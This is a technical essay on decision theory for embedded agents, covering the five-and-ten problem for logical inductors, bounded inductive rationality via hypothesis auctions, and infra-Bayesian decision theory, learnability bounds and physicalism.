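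Garrabrant's other obstacle persists even when the predictor can foresee the trials. The agent knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent receives up to \$100 extra, depending on the probability the predictor gives to the agent taking the \$5 if the bit had been 0. The best plan is to take the \$5 when the bit is 0 and the \$10 when it is 1. Against a good predictor, this pays \$5 half the time and \$110 the other half, an average of \$57.50. But there is no bonus when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 the agent can't change what it would have done had the bit been 0. So the agent learns to take the \$10 every time and averages \$10.

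Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to the better plan, so it would choose to replace its decision rule. A Bayesian can follow updateless decision theory, which picks a whole plan using the probabilities held before any observations. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its early prices may be nonsense and its later ones come from continued computation. In 2017 Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction. He thought the problem mattered in practice, since poker players and people who keep secrets often do well by acting as they would without the information they hold.

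*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* tries to predict the results of untaken actions directly. The inductor and its traders receive a possible action as an extra input, and traders earn rewards for predicting what would follow from it. The agent then uses these predictions to evaluate its options. Scoring the predictions is hard because the agent observes only the result of the action it took.

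### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, defines a reward only for the option an agent chooses, which avoids the question of what reward the other options would have given. In each round $t$, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get. A hypothesis has the same form as an agent. In each round it gives a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ for choosing that option.

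A boundedly rational inductive agent must satisfy two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

Second, it must "cover" every hypothesis in some class, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time limit. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if $h_t > e_t$. If this happens only finitely often, the agent owes the hypothesis nothing. If it happens infinitely often, the agent needs evidence for ignoring those promises. It must have a set $M$ of test rounds, in which it did what the hypothesis recommended, and the hypothesis's record on them,

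$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t),$$

must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds $T$ in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent.

The five-and-ten problem is now easy to solve. Count \$10 as a reward of 1 and \$5 as 0.5, and consider the hypothesis that recommends taking the \$10 and promises a reward of 1. The promised reward always equals the actual reward, so the hypothesis's record is exactly zero on any test set. The agent therefore can't justify rejecting it infinitely often, so from some round onwards the agent's estimate is 1. Because the agent must not overestimate on average, its average reward must approach 1, which requires taking the \$10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The belief that misled the earlier agent doesn't affect this one, because a hypothesis only promises a reward for the option it recommends and can't rule out another option by predicting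 a low reward for it.

The promises also protect against biased testing. An agent that followed whichever policy had earned more on average when tried could wrongly prefer the worse policy if it tried that policy only in rounds where large rewards were available, and the better one only in rounds where every option was poor. With promises, the agent checks whether each policy earned at least as much as it predicted for the particular rounds in which it was tried.

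To prove that such agents exist, Oesterheld and his co-authors construct one that chooses actions by auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance each round, for example $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$ for the $i$th hypothesis on the list. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so any average overestimate of the rewards must also shrink to zero. But each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over all rounds, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

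Suppose a wealthy hypothesis recommends the \$5 and bids 0.5 every round, and the accurate hypothesis about the \$10 is third on the list with no wealth. After 51 rounds, the accurate hypothesis has received just over 0.5 in allowances, so it wins round 52, pays about 0.5 and collects 1. From then on it has enough to bid 1 every round. If it were tenth on the list, it would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds to save enough to outbid the wealthy hypothesis.

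The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it covers, so meeting this criterion takes much less computation than meeting the logical induction criterion. Some extra time is generally unavoidable. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one, and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

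### Predictors and other players

The criterion also handles a decision that no logically omniscient agent can make consistently. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would always prefer the option it wasn't going to choose. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because a hypothesis that predicts 0.5 for that option is always right, while the other option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

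In this problem the agent always earns less than it would have from the option it passed up. Many learning theories require the average shortfall, called regret, to go to zero, which here would require randomizing. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* rejects that requirement because it can favour bad choices. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent certain to take the first option earns 0.75 but would have earned 1 from the second, so its regret is 0.25. An agent certain to take the second option earns 0.25, and the first would have given it the same, so its regret is zero. Minimizing regret therefore favours the second agent, although it earns a third as much.

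In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to give up the smaller sum and collect the larger one. This result relies on a theorem that requires an option that pays at least the promised amount whenever the agent takes it. Garrabrant's version with the \$100 bonus doesn't meet this requirement if the predictor can't foresee which rounds are tests, so the theorem doesn't apply.

When two of these agents play each other, each one's long-run average is at least the amount it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. Almost any outcome that gives both players more than this is possible. For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual betrayal gives each 0.2, and betraying a cooperator gives the betrayer 0.8 and the cooperator 0. Both agents estimate 0.5 and cooperate in nine rounds out of ten. They reserve the other rounds for tests,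 and whenever one agent tests a hypothesis, the other betrays. An agent testing the hypothesis that it can get 0.8 by betraying then gets only 0.2 in every test, so the hypothesis's record falls without limit and the agent may ignore it. Both agents average more than the 0.5 they estimate, so they satisfy both conditions.

Oesterheld and his co-authors consider this a strength, because the agents can cooperate even though each cares only about the current round's reward. But the tests are misleading about what betrayal would earn in an ordinary round, and the criterion still accepts them. The same method can also keep both players at an outcome only slightly better than mutual betrayal. The criterion therefore solves the five-and-ten problem but allows many different outcomes in games.

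The theory also solves the exploration problem only in part. Suppose a hypothesis promises a reward of 1 for an action whose actual reward is 0, and the agent's own estimate is usually below 1. The agent has to take that action infinitely often to justify ignoring the promise. These tests can become rare enough not to affect the average reward, but the theory evaluates each round only by that round's reward, so it cannot represent an action that ruins all later rounds. The agent also lacks the logical inductor's coherent beliefs in the limit. The paper leaves open whether one criterion can provide both coherent beliefs and the theory's guarantees about choices, and whether the theory can help build better real systems.

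### Trader order as preference

A 2026 proposal treats the order in which the inductor's algorithm lists its traders as the agent's preferences, so the stuck agent isn't making a mistake. On this view, an agent whose richest trader keeps it on the \$5 strongly prefers the \$5, and a utility function that ranks \$10 higher doesn't describe it. Anyone who wants an agent that takes the \$10 can list the traders differently.

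*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post written under Ngo's mentorship, gives the background to this idea. It models agents as predictors without a utility function. In this model, an action is a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor believes it. For example, someone who expects to pick up a glass of water does so. A goal is a belief that is both probable and dependent on the agent's actions. The post suggests that long-term goals involve a strong bias. A future Olympian believes "I will win a medal" so firmly that beliefs about diet and training have to adjust to it. The traders' unequal budgets might model such biases, though the post describes this model as not yet fully satisfying.

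Garrabrant's agent has a utility function, written into its source code, and takes the \$5 only because the inductor predicts that the \$10 will pay nothing. Without a utility function, it would be hard to say what makes taking the \$5 wrong, and ordinary decision theory doesn't forbid preferring smaller sums. An experiment can distinguish the agent's mistaken prediction from such a preference. If we force the agent to take the \$10 until the pessimistic trader has lost its money, it will keep taking the \$10 when we stop forcing it. Someone who preferred \$5 would go back to taking it, even after learning that the \$10 pays in full.

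The proposal also has trouble ruling out any choices. Garrabrant's construction extends to any pattern of choices that a program can compute quickly, such as taking the \$10 on even days and the \$5 on odd days. The rich trader predicts both payoffs correctly on even days and makes the \$10 look worthless on odd days, when its bets on the \$10 lapse. So for each such pattern there is a logical inductor that produces it, and under the 2026 reading, each pattern counts as a preference.

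The proposal's answer to a related worry is that a bad bias would cause prediction errors, and a wealthy trader betting on the \$10 might then prevail. The five-and-ten problem produces no such errors. The agent never takes the \$10, so conditional bets on it lapse, and a trader that bets the agent will take it loses every time. Trader order could still help describe how agents differ if an observer had independent evidence of the order, such as the agent's prices for unrelated sentences. Without that evidence, the observer would infer the order from the choice and then use it to explain the same choice.

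The list of hypotheses in Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's auction is just as arbitrary as the list of traders. A bad order can keep the agent taking the \$5 for an extremely long time, but not forever.

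## Infra-Bayesian decision theory

The agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer built from an auction can learn from a hypothesis that covers one option at a time, so it doesn't need a complete model of its world. Infra-Bayesianism bases its decision theory on incomplete models. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who began publishing it in 2020, replace the single probability distribution of a Bayesian hypothesis with a set of distributions, without assigning weights to them. The agent picks the plan whose worst result across the set is best.

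### Why the truth is missing from the list

An embedded agent lacks the space to store a complete model of its world and the computing power to run one. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this limitation "irreflexivity". A Bayesian agent is nonetheless certain that one of its hypotheses is true. Gelb quotes Kosoy's remark that such agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

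In the earlier example, a Bayesian that considered only two biases for a fair coin kept swinging between them. Adding more hypotheses doesn't always help. Suppose an agent starts by treating every fixed bias as equally likely, and the flips come as 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the agent gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. It then gives heads about one third, and the next 64 flips are all heads. Its estimate never settles, even though the sequence follows a simple rule.

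A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that learners need hypotheses they can compute. Suppose a learner must find out which of two rules is being used to assign numbers to networks. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that all connect to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which no two points connect. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can distinguish the rules by submitting a network in which all $n$ points connect to each other, since the first rule gives $n$ and the second gives 1. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and also includes an exact description of the universe.

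Kosoy and Appel's solution is to have the agent learn a property of its world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they posted under the names Vanessa and Diffractor, gives the example "every other bit is a 0". The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions over bit streams with this property. The hypothesis is still true if the remaining bits come from a process far too complex for the agent to model. So the theory keeps a weak form of realizability. The true environment has to fit one of the agent's sets, but the agent doesn't need a complete description of that environment.

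### Murphy and the coloured balls

In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis is a closed convex set $\kappa$ of probability distributions, also called a credal set. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. If the agent receives reward $r(a,s)$ for choosing $a$ in state $s$, it chooses

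$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{\nu \in \kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \nu}[r(a,s)]$$

Diffractor and Vanessa call the imagined adversary who picks the worst distribution in the set "Murphy." Making the set convex can give Murphy more distributions to choose from, but it doesn't lower the worst-case expected reward, because the expected reward under an average of two distributions is never below the lower of their two expected rewards.

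Suppose an agent knows only that between 30 and 60 per cent of the balls in an urn are red. It can bet on the colour of the next ball and win \$100 if it is right, or take a sure \$35.

| Choice | Expected payment if 30% are red | Expected payment if 60% are red | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | \$30 | \$60 | \$30 |
| Bet against red | \$70 | \$40 | \$40 |
| Sure payment | \$35 | \$35 | \$35 |

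The agent ranks the bet against red first, the sure \$35 second and the bet on red last. A Bayesian who thought every share from 30 to 60 per cent was equally likely would value the bet on red at \$45 and so prefer it to the sure payment.

For any Bayesian, the values of the two bets add up to \$100, but here they add up to \$70. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that many people choose in a similar way. In experiments on the Ellsberg paradox, people usually pay less for a bet on an urn of unknown composition than for the same bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability for red explains this. The experiments show that people dislike this kind of uncertainty, but not that they are right to dislike it.

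The agent has to judge its plans as a whole. If somebody offers it each bet for \$45, each looks like a loss on its own, but buying both guarantees a profit of \$10. Similarly, if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, it wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the worst case rises to \$50. This assumes that Murphy can't predict the coin. Diffractor and Vanessa don't want their theory to rely on that, because an embedded agent's source of randomness may be biased, open to inspection or missing.

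An infra-Bayesian agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has them. Suppose it gives equal weight to the hypothesis that between 30 and 60 per cent of the balls are red and the hypothesis that exactly 70 per cent are. Murphy chooses the worst case within each hypothesis but can't change the weights, so the agent values the bet on red at half of \$30 plus half of \$70, or \$50.

Kosoy's first objection to averaging over the set and going back to being a Bayesian, in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is technical. When the space has infinitely many dimensions, it is unclear what such an average would be. Gelb gives an example where averaging loses money. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes, and picks one to ask. A right answer wins \$1.10 and a wrong one costs \$1. Bob, a Bayesian,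 expects to be right half the time and to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega foresees how he would answer both questions and asks one that he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set that includes every way Omega might pick the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, her worst case is negative, so she refuses to bet. Gelb notes that Bob could also avoid losing by believing that his answers somehow influence the truth, but that would be an odd belief.

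### Updating without regretting the plan

Updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

- In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
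- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, the best fixed plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up. It earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Naming the side that came up earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

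Now the coin lands heads. Both environments made this equally likely, so Bayes' rule doesn't favour either. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent no longer sees any reason to prefer "tails". It has forgotten that its plan for tails was worth more in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" after tails contributes 0.5 to the average reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps these amounts in its accounts, the original plan wins again:

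| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

An infradistribution is a set of distributions with this extra bookkeeping. Each member is a pair $(m, b)$, where $m$ is a probability distribution multiplied by some scale factor and $b$ is a number that records reward from branches that didn't happen. The pair assigns a reward function $f$ the value $m(f) + b$, and Murphy picks the pair with the lowest value. Let $L$ be 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, and let $g$ be the reward that the agent's plan earns on each history. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the update is

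$$(m,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(m \cdot L,\;\; b + m((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

The agent then shifts and rescales all the pairs together so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. This doesn't change which plan is best. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this by running a Bayesian agent and a one-member infra-Bayesian agent on the same four problems, and the two agents made exactly the same choices.

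The update formula contains $g$, so the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its goals and on what it would have done after a different observation. For example, if it had planned to say "heads" after tails, the amounts carried over would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would be the better answer after heads too. In Bayesian theory, two people with the same prior and evidence end up with the same beliefs, whatever their goals. Infra-Bayesian agents may not, because their update rule is designed to keep plans consistent.

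### Newcomb's problem

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000 and an opaque box holds either \$1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A perfect predictor has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

Newcomb's problem is difficult for a theory of environments because the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's policy, while an ordinary environment responds only to actions. Diffractor and Vanessa get around this by letting Murphy choose between two ordinary environments, one in which the predictor expected the agent to take one box and one in which it expected the agent to take both. They also give the agent infinite reward, which they call "Nirvana", if it ever does something the predictor didn't expect.

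| Rule | Agent takes | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Nirvana | One box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 | \$0 |
| No Nirvana | Both | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| Nirvana | One box | \$1,000,000 | Infinite | \$1,000,000 |
| Nirvana | Both | Infinite | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

Without the rule, Murphy always leaves the box empty and the agent takes both boxes. With it, Murphy avoids any environment where the prediction fails, because the agent would get infinite reward there. The prediction therefore matches the policy, and the agent takes one box and gets the million.

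The trick depends on the worst-case rule. For an agent that averaged over the two environments, the chance of infinite reward would outweigh everything else. The trick also fails if the agent may choose at random. An agent that tosses a coin has an even chance of surprising the predictor in either environment, so both have infinite expected reward, and Murphy has no environment with finite expected reward to choose. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore allow only deterministic policies.

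*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* doesn't use infinite rewards. Its probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part represents a logical contradiction, such as an agent doing what a perfect predictor said it wouldn't. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss. Contradictions add no loss, so Murphy avoids them. A co-author of the original sequence later wrote that the Nirvana trick "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible". That would encourage a realist, since an arbitrary patch wouldn't usually follow from a cleaner version of the theory.

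The same method handles a case that evidential decision theory, under which an agent picks the action that would be the best news, gets wrong. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost \$1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner's response sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay \$1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying would be evidence that there are no termites, so an agent following evidential decision theory pays. But an owner who pays loses \$10,990 on average and one who refuses loses \$10,000, because the policy doesn't affect whether there are termites.

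Murphy can't make refusal look worse by assuming that the blackmailer expected payment. The letter would then arrive 99 per cent of the time, but the owner would refuse, contradicting the prediction and eliminating all of that probability. The remaining 1 per cent still contributes \$10,000 to the expected loss, so the infra-Bayesian owner refuses.

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$100, and on tails it pays the agent \$10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns \$4,950 on average, and the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts the value of the other branch. Garrabrant's agent couldn't solve the similar problem with a secret random bit because it ignored what it would have done had the bit been different.

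But the theory still fails with some predictors. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one if and only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. The agent plans to do exactly this, and to take both boxes if the larger one is empty. Murphy can choose the environment where the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes on seeing the larger one full. The larger box is then empty, so the agent takes both and gets \$1,000. Nothing contradicts the prediction, because the agent never sees a full box. The agent's plan therefore guarantees no more than always taking both boxes. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, Murphy's choice risks a failed prediction, and the Nirvana rule works again. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a theorem that relates the agent's optimal policy to the best policy for the original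 problem, under a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, this means that the environment can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked why a Bayesian couldn't do just as well with updateless decision theory. The reply was that realizability is the main advantage. That seems right, because none of these puzzles requires a set of distributions if the agent already knows how the predictor works. For example, Aryal and colleagues' program plays a version of Newcomb's problem in which taking one box yields 10 if the predictor expected that and 0 otherwise, and taking both yields 1 more in either case. The program correctly takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, but it is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

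### What "learnable" means

A Bayesian learner's regret is usually the reward it would have earned by knowing the true environment, minus what it actually earned. An infra-Bayesian agent can't hope to know the true environment, so it needs a different standard. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider an agent that chooses an action in each of $T$ rounds, makes an observation and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A model $M$ gives each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst expected reward of action $a$ under the model. The regret of an algorithm $\pi$ is

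$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \,\models\, M} \Big( T \cdot \max_a f^M(a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \Big)$$

where $\theta \models M$ means that the environment $\theta$ always stays within the sets that $M$ allows. Within them, it may change from round to round and react to everything the agent has done. If a model guarantees 0.4 a round for the best action, the standard over 10,000 rounds is 4,000.

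A class of models is learnable if some algorithm, which may depend on $T$, has regret of at most a constant times $T^p$ on every model in the class, for some $p$ below 1. The average shortfall per round then shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. If regret is $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the average shortfall is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million.

In this framework, an early mistake can't reduce the guarantee available later, because the sets stay the same. The bounds therefore don't solve the problem of a single disastrous trial, a problem that also limits the agents Garrabrant and Oesterheld studied.

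### The bounds so far

Kosoy's 2024 thesis studies problems in which an agent repeatedly picks from a possibly infinite collection of actions. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The average total number of trips residents make to the beach and the cinema is fixed, but the city doesn't know it. The split between the two destinations can change daily for any reason, including how the lights are set. Each possible value of this average is a hypothesis, and its set contains every split.

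The thesis proves a regret bound that grows as $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, under four assumptions:

- A distribution's average outcome alone determines whether it belongs to the set.
- The permitted averages satisfy linear equations, like the fixed total number of trips.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too abruptly.
- A finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis, and these numbers enter the equations linearly.

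The bound improves to a multiple of $\log N$ if every mistaken hypothesis that would lead the agent to a bad action also makes clearly wrong predictions about that action, because the agent then soon rules out the hypothesis by acting on it.

The assumption about equations is a serious restriction. Kosoy proves that for one family of hypotheses close to simple inequalities, regret can grow roughly as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions, regret grows as $N^{0.9}$, so after a million rounds the average regret per round falls only to about a quarter of its initial value, ignoring constants. Beliefs such as "between 30 and 60 per cent of the balls are red" are inequalities, so the most natural kind of infra-Bayesian belief falls outside the thesis's main theorem.

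Appel and Kosoy's later theory allows any convex sets. It measures how hard a class is to learn by how much reward an agent must give up to tell apart models that make similar predictions. If this loss shrinks fast enough as the models become more alike, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, the class is learnable. If the loss shrinks too slowly, the class isn't learnable. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but they determine which classes are learnable whenever good enough estimates are possible.

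They apply the theory to two settings. In the linear setting of the thesis, they reduce the regret's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from quadratic to linear. The second setting is tasks that restart after $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where Murphy can choose among several outcomes at every step. They prove a regret bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, if the expected total reward stays within a limit. The best earlier bound, from research on two-player games, grew as $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

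None of these results comes with an efficient algorithm. In *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits* (2024), Kosoy suggests that for the linear setting this is probably because nobody has yet done the work of finding one. She regards the thesis as testing whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an impossible amount of data, and as showing that it does not in this simple case.

The 2025 paper uses a betting market for estimation. Each model has a bettor who profits if the market's odds stray too far from what the model allows, and an extra pessimistic bettor profits if the market expects too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true model can't keep winning, because it would end up with more than all the money, so the odds must become accurate. *New paper infra-Bayesian decision estimation theory*, the announcement of the result, describes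 this as a tight connection with logical induction. Appel and Kosoy cite Garrabrant's work as an inspiration for their market, so the resemblance is weaker evidence for realism than it would be if the two theories of embedded reasoning had been developed independently.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without actions or probabilities. For each case, the learner predicts a set of possible labels. It makes a mistake if the set omits the actual label or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, a program that learns Python syntax should predict that only "=" can follow "2=" at the start of a file, but should allow many symbols after "2==". Kosoy proves that for any class of hypotheses, the smallest achievable number of mistakes over $N$ cases is bounded by a constant, grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, or grows in proportion to $N$. The $\sqrt{N}$ category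 doesn't exist in the classical theory, where each case has one correct label.

Learning can be much slower when hypotheses allow several labels for a case. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and 1,000 hypotheses, and hypothesis $k$ says that case $k$ always has label 1 while every other case can have label 0 or 1. Seeing a 1 eliminates nothing, and seeing a 0 eliminates only one hypothesis. A learner may make 999 mistakes, whereas with 1,000 hypotheses that each give one label per case, it never needs to make more than nine. These results also assume that the true hypothesis is in the class.

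### The cost of pessimism

One objection to this pessimism is that the real world isn't adversarial. Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic, using a choice between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The Bayesian agents in the table choose whichever arm looks best at the time.

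| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

Regret here is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times. Pessimism protects against a badly wrong prior and sacrifices little reward, but a Bayesian with the right prior does at least as well in both settings.

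Appel and Kosoy reply that a good infra-Bayesian learner can do better than its most pessimistic model guarantees. Several models can be true at once, and a learner with low regret on all of them does at least about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. Suppose an agent has one model on which an arm's average reward is at least 0.3 and another on which it is at least 0.6. If the actual average is 0.7, both models are true, and a learner with low regret on both must end up averaging about 0.6 or more.

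The reply works only if the agent has the more favourable model. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the agent knows only that one arm pays between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and that the exact values may change every round. It always picks the second arm, because that guarantees 0.4. If the first arm always pays 0.7 and the second 0.4, the agent earns 0.3 less than it could every round. Its regret is still zero by Appel and Kosoy's definition, because it earns all that its only model guarantees. Kosoy acknowledges in the thesis that this definition is weaker than the usual one, which compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy accept it because, in multi-step problems, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

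How the agent combines its hypotheses also affects how pessimistic it is. Suppose one hypothesis is that a meteor will destroy everything whatever the agent does. If this hypothesis has a weight of 1 per cent, it lowers the value of every plan without changing how the plans rank. If Murphy can choose the hypothesis instead, every plan has the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

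### Environments that are worse than random

Worst-case reasoning can also make a guess look worse than a random one. Suppose an agent wins \$1 for correctly guessing a bit that it knows nothing about. Whichever value it guesses, its set of distributions includes one where the other value always comes up, so it values the guess at nothing and would prefer a sure cent. Ingrid refuses to bet for the same reason. Her refusal is wise if Omega picks the questions, but if someone picks them at random, she gives up 5 cents a round.

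She could avoid this by tossing a coin that the questioner can't predict, since she would then be right half the time whichever question came up. Without such a coin, she needs a second hypothesis, in which the questioner picks questions at random. If that hypothesis were true, a learner with low regret would collect the 5 cents, although it would have to accept some bets to find out.

An environment can also be worse than any the agent has allowed for. If only 10 per cent of the balls are red, an agent whose set runs from 30 to 60 per cent will pay up to \$30 for a bet that is worth \$10. The regret bounds don't apply here, because they cover only environments that fit at least one of the agent's models. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore be as overconfident about its sets as a Bayesian is about a prior, even though it is cautious about the uncertainty within them.

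### Where the sets come from

Someone still has to choose the hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues argue that a Bayesian can't act on the ranges for the two arms without first inventing a prior, while the infra-Bayesian can use the ranges directly. They grant that a uniform prior would lead to the same choice. But the infra-Bayesian's choice depends just as much on where the ranges end. If the lower limit for the first arm were 0.45 instead of 0.3, the agent would switch to that arm. The theory therefore keeps the kind of arbitrariness that AIXI has in its choice of universal machine, but moves some of it from the weights on hypotheses to the boundaries of sets. An agent that also has a prior over its sets has both kinds.

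Appel and Kosoy argue in defence that constraints are often much easier to state and learn than a complete model. A robot's designers may be able to describe how objects fall and how the robot's arm moves, but not predict what the people in the room will do. An agent can also include both broad and narrow sets among its models, because Appel and Kosoy's bound on the estimator's total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Doubling that number adds less than 1 to the bound. But the overall regret also depends on how much reward the agent loses in telling the models apart, and for some simple classes, like Kosoy's near-inequalities, learning remains slow however accurately the agent estimates outcomes.

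## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the bridge transform

An infra-Bayesian agent can choose well without a complete model of its world, but in the 2020 version of the theory it was still Cartesian, meaning that the theory assumed a boundary between the agent and its environment. In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesian physicalism to remove that boundary. A hypothesis in this theory describes the universe without reference to anyone's senses, and the agent uses it to work out whether its own program is running in that universe, and on what inputs.

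### The camera that goes black

A Cartesian agent needs to predict its observations, such as the pixels of its camera, but the laws of physics describe quantum fields or particles. In a 2022 interview with Filan, Kosoy pointed out that no physical theory is phrased in terms of what her eyes will see when she moves her head two degrees to the right. A Cartesian hypothesis must therefore add "bridge rules" to the laws of physics. These rules translate physical states into the agent's observations and the agent's actions into physical changes.

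Bridge rules are long and messy, which undermines the reason for preferring short hypotheses. AIXI gives short programs more weight because we expect the world to follow simple laws, but the true hypothesis isn't short once it includes the bridge rules. Picking out a robot's camera within the universe also takes about as much information as picking out a clump of dust in space, so the agent starts with no more reason to think it is a robot than to think it is dust.

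Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. The agent has to consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, when the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. A Cartesian agent describes everything in terms of its observations, so "all pixels are black" is a very short condition. If that condition adds 20 bits to the hypothesis, the strange hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of normal physics, and nothing the agent sees before the towel lands can lower that ratio. In physical terms, the camera is a complicated lump of matter with no special role, so a law that mentioned it would be extremely long. Kosoy thinks a scientist should discard such a hypothesis immediately.

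One towel would refute this hypothesis, but a camera might show many other simple things for the first time. A defender of AIXI can answer that AIXI's bound on log loss still holds, so bridge rules of 8,000 bits add at most 8,000 bits to the total loss.

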